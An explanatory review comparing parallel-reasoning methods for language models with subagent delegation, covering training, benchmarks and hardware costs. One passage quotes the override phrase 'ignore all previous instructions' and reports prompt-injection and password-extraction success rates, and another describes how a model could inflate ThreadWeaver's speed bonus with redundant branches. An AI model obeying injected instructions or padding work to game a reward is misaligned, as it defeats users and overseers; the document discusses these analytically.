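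Adaptive Parallel Reasoning, the earliest of the four systems, is closer to delegation (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*). The parent writes a separate message for each branch, and the branch receives nothing else. The branch also determines what to return. If its search fails, it returns no solution, so the parent's context stays short but the parent gets no record of what the branch tried.

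| System | What a branch inherits | What returns at the join | How the model learns to branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Parallel Reasoning | Only the parent's message | A short message from the branch | Imitates a search program, then reinforcement learning |
| Multiverse | All the text so far | The branch's full text, as stored keys and values | Imitates 1,000 rewritten traces |
| ThreadWeaver | All the text so far | The branch's full text, which the model reads again | Imitates rewritten traces and then its own, then reinforcement learning |
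| Native Parallel Reasoner | All the text so far | The branch's full text, as stored keys and values | Reinforcement learning on the format, imitates its own traces, then more reinforcement learning |

### Gains in accuracy and gains in speed

Pan and colleagues found by far the largest gain in accuracy, but under conditions that favour branching. Their models played Countdown, which involves combining four numbers to reach a target. With 1, 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 10, for example, (8 − 6) × (4 + 1) works. They trained small models from scratch, some to search in a single sequence and others to pass parts of the search to branches. Each context held only 4,096 tokens, so a long sequential search ran out of room. After reinforcement learning, the branching model solved 83.4% of the problems and the sequential one 60.0%.

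Branching also helped at equal budgets. With about 20,000 tokens per problem, and before any reinforcement learning, the branching model solved 80.1% of problems, while a vote among seven sequential searches solved 66.6%. With about five seconds per problem, the figures were 75.2% and 57.3%, though the branches ran on extra processors. Below about 4,000 tokens the branching model did worse, because organising the branches used part of the budget. A sequential model with a longer context might have closed much of the gap.

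The other three systems started from capable models with room for long reasoning, and their accuracy changed much less. The table below shows Multiverse's results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students.

| System | Test | Accuracy with branches | Accuracy of sequential baseline | Speed measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Parallel Reasoning | Countdown | 83.4% | 60.0% | More accurate in the same time |
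| Multiverse | AIME 2024 | 53.8% | 54.6% | Total tokens 1.18 times the longest path |
| ThreadWeaver | Six mathematics tests | 71.9% | 72.2% | 1.22 times as fast as the baseline, in tokens on the longest path |
| Native Parallel Reasoner | Eight reasoning tests | 65.0% | 62.0% | 2.9 to 4.6 times as many tokens per second |

The speed measures aren't comparable, and only ThreadWeaver's directly compares how long two models take to reach an answer. Its figure of 1.22 is an average over problems, while the average longest path fell from 15,100 tokens to 13,200, a ratio of 1.14. Lian and colleagues also timed 50 problems. One processor working sequentially took an average of 162 seconds per problem, and four processors running branches took 142, about 12% less.

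ThreadWeaver's results also show why the ratio of total tokens to the longest path can be a poor guide to speedup. On AIME 2025 the ratio was 1.18, but the model was only 1.03 times as fast as the baseline, because it wrote 27,300 tokens to the baseline's 24,600. On Minerva Math, a set of science and mathematics questions, the ratio was only 1.14, but the model was 1.53 times as fast. It wrote 8,400 tokens to the baseline's 10,600, so more of the gain came from shorter reasoning than from branching.

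The speedups are modest partly because branches differ so much in length. In the traces that ThreadWeaver's model generated for its own training, about 68% of the tokens were in parallel blocks, with about 2.5 branches per block. The total token count was 1.22 times that of the longest path, compared with about 1.7 times if the branches had been equally long.

Multiverse also gained mainly in speed. When Yang and colleagues gave Multiverse and a sequential model the same generation time, Multiverse scored about two percentage points higher because it could generate more tokens. The average speedup was 18.5% for most problems, and the reported "up to 2×" speedup comes from the few that split unusually well.

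Native Parallel Reasoner is the only one of the three that clearly beat its sequential baseline on accuracy, but that comparison overstates the gain from parallel training. The model that Wu and colleagues started from averaged 63.7%. Sequential reinforcement learning lowered that average, and parallel training raised it by only 1.3 points. Their headline gain of 24.5 points is over a weaker model that doesn't reason at length before answering. The speed figure is in tokens per second, so a model that writes four times as fast would take just as long to answer if it also wrote four times as much.

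### Where the training examples come from

Written text almost never splits and rejoins, so a language model has few examples to learn from. But Yang and colleagues found steps that could have run in parallel in over 98% of the reasoning traces they examined from two models, with about seven such opportunities per trace. When they described a parallel format to models and asked them to use it, the models marked only a small fraction of these opportunities. A simple classifier that read a model's final-layer activations also couldn't predict when such steps were about to begin. Models seem to write independent steps without representing them as independent, though the classifier could have missed information in earlier layers.

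Yang and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite 1,000 sequential traces. It outlined each trace, found the independent steps, grouped them into branches, restored the details and added a list of subtasks and a conclusion. It also removed words such as "similarly", which make no sense in a branch that has no access to what came before.

A rewriter knows how the solution turned out, so it may divide the work in a way that a model couldn't have planned when it wrote the list. Lian and colleagues therefore used rewriting only to get started. They had GPT-5 lightly edit traces from Qwen3-8B, the model they wanted to train, and kept 959 of them. After training on these, Qwen3-8B generated new traces with real branches, and they kept the 17,491 that were well formed and had correct answers.

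The model's accuracy depended heavily on whose reasoning it imitated. Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% on AIME 2024 before any of this training, 74.5% after training on the 959 edited traces, and 62.2% after training on about 1,000 traces from Multiverse, which came from a stronger model with a different style. Learning to branch therefore lowered accuracy somewhat at first, and reinforcement learning had to restore it.

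Wu and colleagues trained their model without using a second one. Simply forcing it to use a parallel format cut its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 47.5% to 17.5%, so they used reinforcement learning to teach it the format gradually while it still wrote in sequence. They then selected its correct, well-formed traces, trained the original model on them with the mask, and finished with reinforcement learning on real branches.

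### Rewarding useful branches

A model that can branch may not do so, or may branch pointlessly. *Parallel-R1* (2025) describes a system that learned the parallel format on easy problems and was then trained on harder ones with reinforcement learning. According to Xie and Lian, its developers rewarded parallel structure 20% of the time, which raised the share of answers with branches from 13.6% to 63% but had little effect on accuracy. When they removed a reward of this kind after 200 training steps, the model went back to sequential reasoning. Kimi K2.5's developers had the same problem with subagents and called it serial collapse.

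Pan's model did the opposite. Reinforcement learning rewarded it only for correct answers, yet its average number of branches rose from 6.1 to 8.2, probably because its tiny context left no other way to search further. The model learned to search more but not better. When the researchers made it use ten branches, its accuracy was 83.2% before reinforcement learning and 83.3% after.

ThreadWeaver's reward encourages a short longest path, but only when the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct one earns

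$$r = 1 + \min\!\left(0.5\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{longest}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right),\; 0.2\right),$$

where $L_{\text{longest}}$ is the number of tokens on the longest path and $L_{\text{total}}$ is the number in the whole trace. The example with 20! would earn a bonus of 0.5 × (1 − 170/270), or about 0.19. Because the bonus can't exceed 0.2, the model has little reason to give up accuracy for it.

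A model could still raise its bonus by adding redundant work. If it computed the power of 2 twice, in separate branches, the total would rise to 330 tokens and the bonus would reach its maximum, but the answer would come no sooner. Lian and colleagues saw no clear sign of this during training, and a limit of 40,000 tokens per trace discouraged it.

The usual way of comparing rewards caused a subtler problem. In each training step, the model attempts a problem eight times and learns from how each attempt's reward differs from the average. Many methods divide these differences by their standard deviation. When all eight answers are correct, the rewards differ only by small speed bonuses, and the division makes these count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. Leaving out the division raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 74.8% to 79.9% and shortened the longest path.

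Wu and colleagues made the format compulsory instead. They discarded every malformed attempt and rewarded the rest only for accuracy. Their model then branched on every test problem, while Multiverse, which had no reinforcement learning, branched on 46% to 76%, depending on the test. Wu and colleagues count this as a success, but always branching isn't obviously desirable, since, as Xie and Lian point out, using parallel search to solve 25 + 42 is wasteful.

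Even well-formed branches can duplicate each other. In one ThreadWeaver failure, the model was finding how many zeros 42! ends with. It assigned the calculation to one branch and a check on smaller numbers to another, but both branches did both jobs. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) finds widespread duplication in 1,156 parallel blocks from a reproduction of Parallel-R1, with branches often paraphrasing one another. Rewarding only the final answer encourages this duplication, because every branch drifts towards whichever approach has worked most often. *OPE* (2026) also identifies overlap between branches as a bottleneck, and uses outlines to make them differ.

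Branching may also help more during training than afterwards. Xie and Lian raise this question because Parallel-R1 treats branching mainly as a way to make a model explore more varied solutions while it learns. *SPIRAL* (Goodman, 2026) gets some of the benefit without any spawn instruction. It samples complete attempts independently, but trains the model to make them useful as a set to a final attempt that reads them all. It performed up to 15% better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

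### Subtasks and trials

Branches can be parts of a solution, like the powers of 2 and 3, or competing attempts at one. *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) calls the parts subtasks and the attempts trials. One of its examples asks a model to make 24 from 6, 9, 9 and 10. The model could try many combinations at once, but it tries them one at a time, including 10 × (9 − 6) − 9 = 21 and (9 + 9) × (10 − 6) = 72, before it finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 = 24.

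Zhang and colleagues argue that earlier systems concentrated on subtasks and missed most of the opportunity to run steps in parallel. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials (competing attempts) made up 65.5% of the parallelizable steps in DeepSeek-V4's reasoning. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had found that about 79% of the branches in their traces were subtasks or separate cases that all contributed to the answer. The two studies used different questions and categories, and classifying a step as a separate case or a competing attempt can be a matter of judgement.

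Parason starts from ThreadWeaver's training data and adds separate rewards for subtasks and trials. Its best version averaged 84.7% on four mathematics tests, compared with 81.0% for ThreadWeaver. Its ratio of total tokens to tokens on the longest path was about 1.7, and on AIME 2024 it ran 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast with parallel branches as it did sequentially. But this doesn't make it faster than ThreadWeaver. On three of the tests, one version of Parason with a ratio of 1.71 had an average longest path of 15,700 tokens, while ThreadWeaver's was 13,300 with a ratio of only 1.18. Parason's extra branches seem to have improved accuracy rather than speed.

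Trials also make waiting for the slowest branch more wasteful. *Second Thought* (2026) notes that this wait is a general drawback of parallel reasoning. It is unavoidable with subtasks because the model needs every result, but with trials one success may be enough. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) finds that when branches vote on an answer, a few run far longer than the rest, and the majority usually settles well before they finish. Software can then stop the remaining branches, but isolated branches can't use one another's discoveries. In the puzzle, one branch could find 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9 while the others kept trying combinations that no longer mattered.

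## Streams of thought that run together inside one model

Threads waste less work if they can read each other's output while still writing their own, because they can then stop, change direction or divide the work again. Researchers have built systems that allow this, and some require no extra training of the model.

### Workers that share a cache

In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) ran several instances of one model, which they call workers, on a shared KV cache. Each worker writes its own text, but the keys and values it adds to the cache are immediately available to the others. The prompt leaves the workers to decide how to collaborate.

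The main technical difficulty is that a language model continues from the end of a text, so each worker's own text must come last in what it reads. With two workers, the first reads the problem, then the second worker's text, then its own. The second reads the two workers' texts in the opposite order, so the same stored words must appear at two different positions.

Most current models mark positions by rotation. A token's attention score for an earlier token depends on how well its own list of numbers, called a query, matches the earlier token's key. The model rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so only the difference between the angles affects the match. If $\rho(q,i)$ is the query $q$ rotated for position $i$, and $k$ is a key at position $j$, then

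$$\langle \rho(q,i),\, \rho(k,j)\rangle = \langle \rho(q,i-j),\, k\rangle.$$

The software can therefore leave every stored key unchanged and rotate only the new token's query, by a different amount for each block of text. This lets two workers read the same cache in different orders without copying it.

The resulting cache doesn't match any text that a model could have read from beginning to end. If the first worker wrote its third sentence when the second had finished only two, the keys and values for that sentence reflect only those two sentences from the second worker, even after it writes more. Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this mismatch in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, but find that models can use such a cache anyway.

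Rodionov and colleagues mostly tested QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 817 hard mathematics problems with no obvious way to divide them. Several workers reached a given accuracy in fewer forward passes than one worker, but two workers write two tokens per pass, so they used up to twice as many tokens. A fairer comparison is with two workers that solved each problem separately, with the model then reading both solutions and giving an answer. This method also did better than one worker, but not as well as workers with a shared cache. Reading each other's text therefore seems to have helped beyond the benefit of a second attempt.

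Rodionov and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how well pairs of workers collaborated. Pairs that could read each other's unfinished sentences were rated clearly higher than pairs that could read only finished paragraphs. The ratings measure how the workers behaved, not whether their answers were correct. Not every model could work this way. The smallest one tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, strayed from the problem.

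Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues (2025) independently developed a similar method in *Group Think*. They give each thread, which they call a thinker, its own range of positions. After a prompt of 100 tokens, for example, one thinker might write in positions 111 to 160 and another in positions 171 to 220. Each forward pass adds a token to every range. When the model writes the token at position 115, it can draw on the token at position 174 if that one already exists.

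In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to list 100 male names. At first, the rate at which a group of thinkers produced different names rose almost in proportion to the number of thinkers, but the advantage over a single thinker shrank as the list filled up. The prompt told the thinkers only to avoid duplication, but they began to specialise in names from different cultures, such as English, ancient Greek and Japanese. Two thinkers could still occasionally produce the same name, because tokens written in the same pass can't depend on each other.

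The thinkers also divided up programming tasks. When two started on the same part of a program, one could notice and switch to another. A single thinker stopped improving well short of a full solution, while groups of four or more came close to one. However, GPT-4.1 scored the groups by counting correct parts wherever they appeared in the text, so the score doesn't show that the parts would have worked together. That matters because the team of subagents rebuilding Lua failed to connect its parts.

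With short token limits, the thinkers did about as well as threads that couldn't read each other, because they used some of their tokens to coordinate. They did better than the isolated threads as the limits or the number of threads grew, because the isolated threads increasingly repeated one another.

Both systems run several full lines of reasoning, since each worker or thinker has its own text and its own next step, and can pursue an idea that the others ignore. The models were small or are now old, and nobody had trained them to work this way, so the results probably understate what a current model could do with suitable training.

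### Sharing memory in newer models

Sharing a cache has become harder since 2025 because many recent open models keep keys and values in only some of their layers. The other layers compress all the text so far into a fixed-size state, so a second worker has no separate entries to look up there.

Yakushev and colleagues found a way round this. In the common versions of these layers, each block of text changes the state by a multiplication and an addition, $S \to SA + B$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ depend on the block. After a block $L$ and then a block $R$, the state is

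$$S_{LR} = (S A_L + B_L)A_R + B_R.$$

The software stores $A$ and $B$ for each block and applies them in whatever order a worker needs, without processing the text again. With single numbers instead of matrices, suppose $L$ halves the state and adds 3, while $R$ halves it and adds 1. Starting from 0, a worker that reads $L$ and then $R$ gets 2.5, and one that reads $R$ and then $L$ gets 3.5.

### A stream for each role

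Su and colleagues train a model to use streams instead of relying on a prompt. They arrange the streams in a table, with a row for each forward pass and a column for each stream. Some columns hold text from outside, such as the user's words, and the model fills in the others.

They use rock-paper-scissors to show what this format makes possible. In an ordinary chat, the game can't be fair because whoever moves second has already read the other player's choice. In the table, the model writes "rock", "paper", "scissors" and "shoot" in successive rows and makes its choice in the next one. If the user's choice arrives in the same row, the model's choice can't depend on it.

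Because each token depends only on earlier rows, tokens in the same row are independent given those rows. This suits rock-paper-scissors, where players must choose without seeing each other's move, but it makes coordination harder. If two streams are planning the conference and each is equally likely to write "Thursday" or "Friday" in the next row, they will disagree half the time. A single stream could write one day and then repeat it, but two streams can't respond to a clash until the following row.

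An ordinary transformer needs two changes to work with this table. First, the attention mask lets a token draw on text in any column of any earlier row. Second, each stream numbers its own positions from zero, so tokens in the same row share a position, and the model learns an extra list of numbers to identify each stream. During training, the software lays the table out row by row. The pattern of permitted attention is then almost the same as for ordinary text, so existing fast code can process it. Empty cells take up no space in the cache.

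Suitable training data hardly exists, because people rarely write down what they were thinking while someone else was talking. Su and colleagues made their own in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote existing questions and answers so that the answer began after only a few words of the question, often with a filler such as "Let me start helping you". Another model checked each piece of the answer and rejected examples that used parts of the question that hadn't arrived yet. In the second, a strong model wrote the whole table one row at a time, which made it hard for the model to use later text by accident.

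### What the streams gained

Su and colleagues first tested a model that solves a problem while the question is still arriving. The table compares two versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained on the usual single stream and the other on parallel streams.

| Test | Accuracy, one stream | Accuracy, parallel streams | Tokens written, one stream | Tokens written, parallel streams | Seconds, one stream | Seconds, parallel streams |
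|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.4% | 88.9% | 649 | 421 | 20.2 | 14.5 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 60.8% | 64.0% | 1,364 | 742 | 45.8 | 26.5 |
| LogicNLI (logic) | 62.0% | 63.6% | 2,050 | 1,322 | 58.3 | 47.4 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.1% | 74.7% | 714 | 249 | 9.7 | 5.5 |

The model with parallel streams could start answering before the question ended, and its accuracy was about the same or slightly better. It was faster on every test, but it also wrote far fewer tokens. Its time fell by a smaller proportion than its token count, so shorter answers could account for the whole speedup. The model had only one line of reasoning, which overlapped with its reading.

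A second experiment is better evidence for parallel reasoning. On the logic test, one stream solved the problem while another checked the solution as it appeared. These are two lines of reasoning, although the second only criticises the first. The comparison model solved the problem first and then reviewed its work. Accuracy was almost the same, at 65.6% with the parallel checker and 65.2% with the later review. The parallel version wrote only 11% fewer tokens but took 79 seconds instead of 133.

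Separate streams also made the models harder to trick. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts an instruction such as "ignore all previous instructions" in a document or other text that the model is supposed to treat as information. In a single stream, the model has to work out which words come from whom. Su and colleagues put the system's instructions, the user's input and the model's reply in separate streams.

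On one set of indirect attacks, the success rate fell from 76% to 42% for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 42% for one based on Qwen3-4B. Neither had any training against attacks. On Gandalf, a game in which attackers try to extract a secret password, at least 95% of attacks still succeeded. Both experiments started from models without safety training, so separate streams might add less to a commercial model that already has other defences.

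Su and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with ten streams, eight of them for thinking, on 3,864 synthetic conversations. In one example, a user asked for a 500-word essay on caffeine and sleep, then changed the request to a haiku about a cat. The thinking streams registered the interruption while the model was writing, and the model stopped writing the essay. In this example, the thinking streams mostly reacted to the same event in different words, although they could hold separate lines of reasoning.

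Other systems are closer to one line of reasoning with more inputs and outputs. *StreamingThinker* (2025) keeps one cache for incoming text and another for reasoning, so a model can think about one sentence while reading the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* describes a system for live conversation that divides continuous input and output into very short turns, so silence and interruptions become part of the model's context. Such a system can listen while it speaks, as a person can, but this doesn't require it to follow two arguments at once.

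### Thinking while an action runs

An agent working alone normally does no reasoning while it writes a command and waits for the result. *Second Thought* uses this time to run four side branches, which start from the main thread's context as soon as the agent finishes its reasoning.

The first branch checks the plan for unverified assumptions, the second recalls earlier instructions that the agent may have neglected, the third prepares next steps for likely results, and the fourth looks for an alternative strategy. For example, if an agent fixing a bug must not change how other programs use a function, the second branch would bring that constraint back into the context before the agent edits the function.

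The branches write independent thoughts of at most 25 words each. When the command's result arrives, the software stops all four branches, discards any unfinished thoughts and adds the finished ones to the main thread's context. A slow branch therefore can't delay the agent. The branches can affect what the agent does next, but not the action already under way.

*Second Thought* tested three models on three sets of tasks. Agents needed fewer turns on average in all nine combinations, but their success rates changed significantly in only two. Both were on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where success rates rose by 12.4 and 10.2 percentage points.

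The experiment also included a control for the extra reasoning, in which the software made the main thread keep reasoning in each turn until it had written at least as many tokens as the four branches would have. This control was possible in four of the nine combinations.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary agent | Longer reasoning in the main thread | Side branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.7% | 49.3% | 52.0% |
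| SWE-Bench Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus | 52.0% | 48.7% | 51.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.6% | 50.6% | 52.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.6-Plus | 39.3% | 46.1% | 51.7% |

The side branches did better than longer reasoning each time, but only by two to five tasks, so the difference in accuracy could partly be luck. The time saving is clearer. In a separate test on 50 programming tasks, the median time fell from 257 to 229 seconds, though the four branches greatly increased the computation needed to read the context.

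The waits were usually too short for the branches to contribute much, and the branches completed at least one thought in only 29% of turns. Making the main thread wait for them to finish raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro from 52.0% to 56.7%, but slowed the agent down. Branches, like subagents, are less useful if they don't know the current plan. The success rate fell to 49.3% when they had the earlier history but not the agent's latest reasoning.

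These are several lines of reasoning, though each lasts only as long as one action. The branch that checks assumptions resembles the background process Mariven imagined, which constantly looks for errors in an agent's plans. But this branch stops whenever a result arrives, and a new one starts after the next round of reasoning.

Yakushev and colleagues built a more general system, AsyncLLM, in which a developer decides which threads can read which. In one example, a thinker thread works on a problem while a writer thread summarises its progress for the user. The writer can read the thinker's text, but the thinker can't read the summary and doesn't need to.

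They used a similar arrangement to watch a computer's logs for faults such as memory leaks. One thread quickly judges whether new log entries matter, while another reasons about the important ones. On 34 tasks with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, this agent found the right answer in 19, after 55% of the log entries on average. A sequential agent that could also answer early was right in 16, after 59% of the entries, and needed 73% more forward passes. Another sequential agent, which read the whole log before answering, was right in 21. The parallel agent's advantage was therefore speed rather than accuracy. Most of its threads directed one line of reasoning towards new information.

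Yakushev and colleagues also let a model write its own arrangement of threads for two scenarios in the video game Doom. The model did well in one and worse in the other. A model that did this reliably could choose its own form of multithreading for each task.

### Several possibilities in one state

Superposed threads would go further and share the same activations. A language model already does something like this just before it chooses a token. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, gave models prompts that mixed examples of different tasks. If some examples match a country with its capital and others with its continent, a model given "France" may assign substantial probabilities to both "Paris" and "Europe", so a single forward pass has worked out both answers. Larger models could handle more tasks at once.

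But the software then picks one token, and the rest of the text usually follows the task that token belongs to. So the model computes several answers at once but usually continues only one line of reasoning.

In Coconut, a form of latent thought that Hao and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), the model feeds its final activations straight back in as the next input. This list of numbers, called a continuous thought, can hold some of each of two promising next steps, so the model can postpone choosing between them.

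*Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu et al., 2025) proved that this can amount to a parallel search. The task is to decide whether a path of arrows leads from one point of a graph to another. Suppose arrows lead from S to A and B, from A to C, from B to D, from C to E, and from D to G. The model has to decide whether S leads to G or to an unconnected point H.

A written chain of thought might try A, C and E, reach a dead end, and then go back to try B. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, each point has its own list of numbers, $u$, and the continuous thought is a scaled sum of the lists for all the points reached so far:

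| Step | Points in the thought | Continuous thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | $u_S$ |
| 1 | S, A, B | $(u_S+u_A+u_B)/\sqrt{3}$ |
| 2 | S, A, B, C, D | $(u_S+u_A+u_B+u_C+u_D)/\sqrt{5}$ |
| 3 | S, A, B, C, D, E, G | $(u_S+u_A+u_B+u_C+u_D+u_E+u_G)/\sqrt{7}$ |

At each step, attention finds every arrow that starts at a point already in the thought and adds the point where that arrow ends. After three steps, the model compares the thought with $u_G$ and $u_H$ and answers G, because only $u_G$ is part of the sum.

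A two-layer transformer can do this in as many steps as there are links in the longest of the shortest routes between points in the graph. The best method Zhu and colleagues know of for a fixed-depth transformer using written chains of thought needs a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points. They also found that models developed such combined states without explicit training to do so.

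The proof assumes that the lists for different points don't overlap, which requires at least as many dimensions as points. With fewer dimensions, the points interfere with each other, which is a form of cross-talk. Suppose each point has a random direction in $d$ dimensions and a thought combines $k$ of them equally. A point that belongs to the thought produces a signal of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, while chance overlaps produce noise of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The signal is therefore about $\sqrt{d/k}$ times as strong as the noise.

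With 1,000 dimensions, that ratio is 10 for a thought that combines 10 points, but only about 3 for one that combines 100. At the lower ratio, if the graph has thousands of points, a few that the search never reached will look like part of the thought. A trained network could arrange its representations better, but it would also need room for everything else it represents.

Hao and colleagues' experiments, in which they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, suggest that superposition suits some problems much better than others. On a logic test that requires searching a graph, Coconut answered 97.0% of questions correctly, compared with 77.5% for an ordinary chain of thought. On school mathematics, Coconut scored lower, at 34.1% compared with 42.9%, although it took far fewer steps. Every possibility in the graph search needs the same operation, following the next arrow, whereas two ways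 of solving a mathematics problem may need different operations, such as addition and division.

The possibilities in Zhu and colleagues' thought are therefore threads only in a loose sense. Each has its own place in the graph and its own outgoing arrows, but no record of how it was reached. If A and B both led to G, the final thought would be the same sum of points and wouldn't show which route had succeeded. This is closer to one search covering many places than to several arguments in progress. Neither the proof nor these experiments show one set of activations carrying four different lines of reasoning like those in the conference example.

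## Which design suits present AI systems better

The largest model that Su and colleagues trained to use parallel streams had ten of them, whereas OpenAI ran about 10,000 subagents at once on a single problem. This seems to support Mariven's judgement that delegation fits the architectures of present AI systems better than several streams of thought in one model. Mariven doesn't argue for the judgement, but the natural argument has four premises:

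1. Developers train language models on single streams of text.
2. The software that serves these models already runs many instances at once.
3. A model can delegate without any new training.
4. Native streams need new training data, attention masks and ways of numbering positions.

"Architecture" can mean the structure of the neural network or of the whole system around it. These premises are mostly about the whole system.

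### Testing the premises

Nearly all deployed models learn to write in a single stream, which Su and colleagues regard as a habit that developers inherited from early chat models. A transformer works on a set of tokens, and only the position numbers and the attention mask put them in order. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can therefore teach an existing model to use several streams. The ten-stream model needed only a few thousand conversations, and Su and colleagues found the training no harder than ordinary fine-tuning for chat. They acknowledge that their models were small and their examples very few compared with the training that reinforces the message format in commercial models. It is still unclear whether a leading model would keep all its ability after such a change.

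Subagents are easy to serve, which is an important advantage. A server treats a subagent as one more request, so it can run the subagent on any machine with room and restart it if something goes wrong. Isolated branches share much of this advantage, since ThreadWeaver runs them as ordinary requests too. Mutually visible streams are harder to serve because they have to advance together and share one cache. The streams of Su and colleagues do have a practical advantage over branches, because the number of streams is fixed. Every forward pass therefore has a predictable workload, and the model doesn't have to learn when to split and rejoin.

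A model can delegate without new training, as Anthropic's 2025 research system did by following instructions, but developers increasingly train models to delegate well. Kimi K2.5 and *E³-Orch* (2026) train only the parent, and *E³-Orch* rewards it for good results, low cost and complete plans. *General learned delegation by clones* (2026) trains a model to start copies of itself in separate contexts. With equal budgets, this model did better than one undivided model on hard mathematics and on questions that combine facts from long texts. Tran and Kiela's untrained teams did worse than one agent on similar questions, though those came with much less text. The best versions of both designs therefore need training, but delegation works tolerably well without it.

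The last premise is true of streams that a model learns to use, but Hogwild! Inference got some reasoning models to share a cache with only a prompt and new software. Training data is also easier to make now that strong models can write it.

Mariven is therefore right about the systems that developers run today. The claim is weaker when applied to the networks themselves, because an ordinary transformer can run parallel streams after modest changes. Superposed threads are the exception and fit present models badly, because a model normally must produce one token per stream after each pass, and ordinary text contains no examples of several arguments in one internal state.

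### Whether extra streams are nearly free

Su and colleagues also argue for native streams on hardware grounds. To produce a token, a processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from memory. Reading them usually takes much longer than the arithmetic, so a single pass through the model can produce tokens for several streams in almost the same time as for one.

Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the processor reads 3.35 terabytes a second. Reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds, whether the pass serves one stream or five. Five streams can therefore write 1,000 tokens each in 21 seconds, while one stream would need 105 seconds to write all 5,000.

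The saving lasts until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. If a model has 70 billion weights and uses each for two operations per token, each token needs 140 billion operations. A processor that does a million billion operations a second finishes these in 0.14 ms, so a single pass could serve about 150 streams before arithmetic became the limit.

Measurements by Su and colleagues fit the claim that extra streams hardly slow a pass down. Their 4-billion-parameter model took about 31 ms per token when it solved a logic problem and then checked its answer in one stream, and about 32 ms per row of the table with a parallel checker. Reading the weights can't explain most of that time, because at 16 bits per weight they take up only 8 GB, which the processor in the example could read in 2.4 ms. Software overhead probably took up much of the rest, so the measurements are weak evidence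 about larger models.

The bigger problem with the argument is that it applies almost equally to subagents. If five subagents run the same model on the same server, the server can put their next tokens into one batch and read the weights once for all five. It can do the same for unrelated requests from different users. If the server's batches are already so large that arithmetic limits its speed, five more native threads add about as much load as five more subagents. The hardware is a good reason to prefer several threads to one long one when the task allows it, but it doesn't favour native threads over subagents.

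This saving is also smaller for some models in small batches. Kimi K2.5 divides many of its weights into 384 groups called experts and uses only 8 of them for each token, according to the Kimi Team. If five threads each used 8 random experts, they would need about 38 different ones in total, so the processor would read nearly five times as much of this part of the model as it would for one thread. In a batch of 200 tokens, almost every expert is already in use, so an extra thread adds very little reading. Again, this applies to both subagents and streams.

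Native streams can gain more by sharing the stored attention state, which the processor also has to read on every pass. Suppose each token's keys and values take up 0.2 MB, so a 20,000-token context takes up 4 GB. Five subagents with separate contexts of this length add 20 GB to the data read on each pass, and a pass takes 27 ms. If five streams share one such context and the software reads it only once per pass, a pass takes 22 ms. With 200,000-token contexts, a pass takes 81 ms for the subagents and 33 ms for the streams.

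This advantage depends on the threads needing the same material. If each needs its own 20,000 tokens, mutually visible streams have to keep all 100,000 in one cache, and the processor reads as much as it would for the subagents. Subagents can also get some of the saving if their contexts begin with identical text, because a server can store that text once, as *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out.

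### Costs that batching doesn't remove

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that multi-agent systems typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because agents repeat context, exchange messages and write summaries for one another. Some of this repetition is now cheap. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), storing a prompt for reuse costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs a tenth of the normal price. If five subagents start from the same 20,000 tokens, the first is billed for the equivalent of 25,000 and the other four for 2,000 each. The total is 33,000 instead of 100,000, while a single model with five streams would process the 20,000 once. The discount doesn't cover material added after the subagents' contexts diverge, and reusing a prompt doesn't restore details that a brief or report left out.

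Mutually visible streams all write into one context, so they fill it faster than subagents, which each have their own. Ten streams that each write one token per pass would fill a 200,000-token context after 20,000 passes. Ten subagents with contexts of that size could write nearly two million tokens between them. The shared limit is probably the most serious obstacle to running hundreds of visible streams, and batching doesn't remove it.

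Streams can communicate much faster than subagents. A stream can use another's finding after one pass, which takes 21 ms in the example. A subagent has to finish its work and then write a report, and a 2,000-token report takes 42 seconds at 21 ms per token. The time spent writing hardly matters in an hour-long search, but it would make close cooperation almost impossible for two threads working on the same paragraph.

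Subagents are easier to isolate when something goes wrong. If one gets stuck or reads a malicious web page, the parent can discard its context and start another. When streams can read one another, a false claim in one immediately reaches all the others. Separate agents can also have separate permissions, so a subagent that reads strangers' emails can be kept from spending money. Su and colleagues suggest that partly isolated streams could do something similar, but leave this to future work. Isolation doesn't protect completely, since a parent may believe a subagent's false report. Anthropic also counts every additional agent as another possible point of failure.

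Delegation also allows the threads to run different models. In *Delegent* (2026), a leading model passed work to a 27-billion-parameter subagent. This cut the leading model's own cost on a set of programming tasks from $2.11 to $0.70 per task without reducing the number solved. Lyu's cheaper subagents had cost more than they saved, so the saving depends on how well the small model does its share. Streams in one model cannot run different models, because the same weights produce them all.

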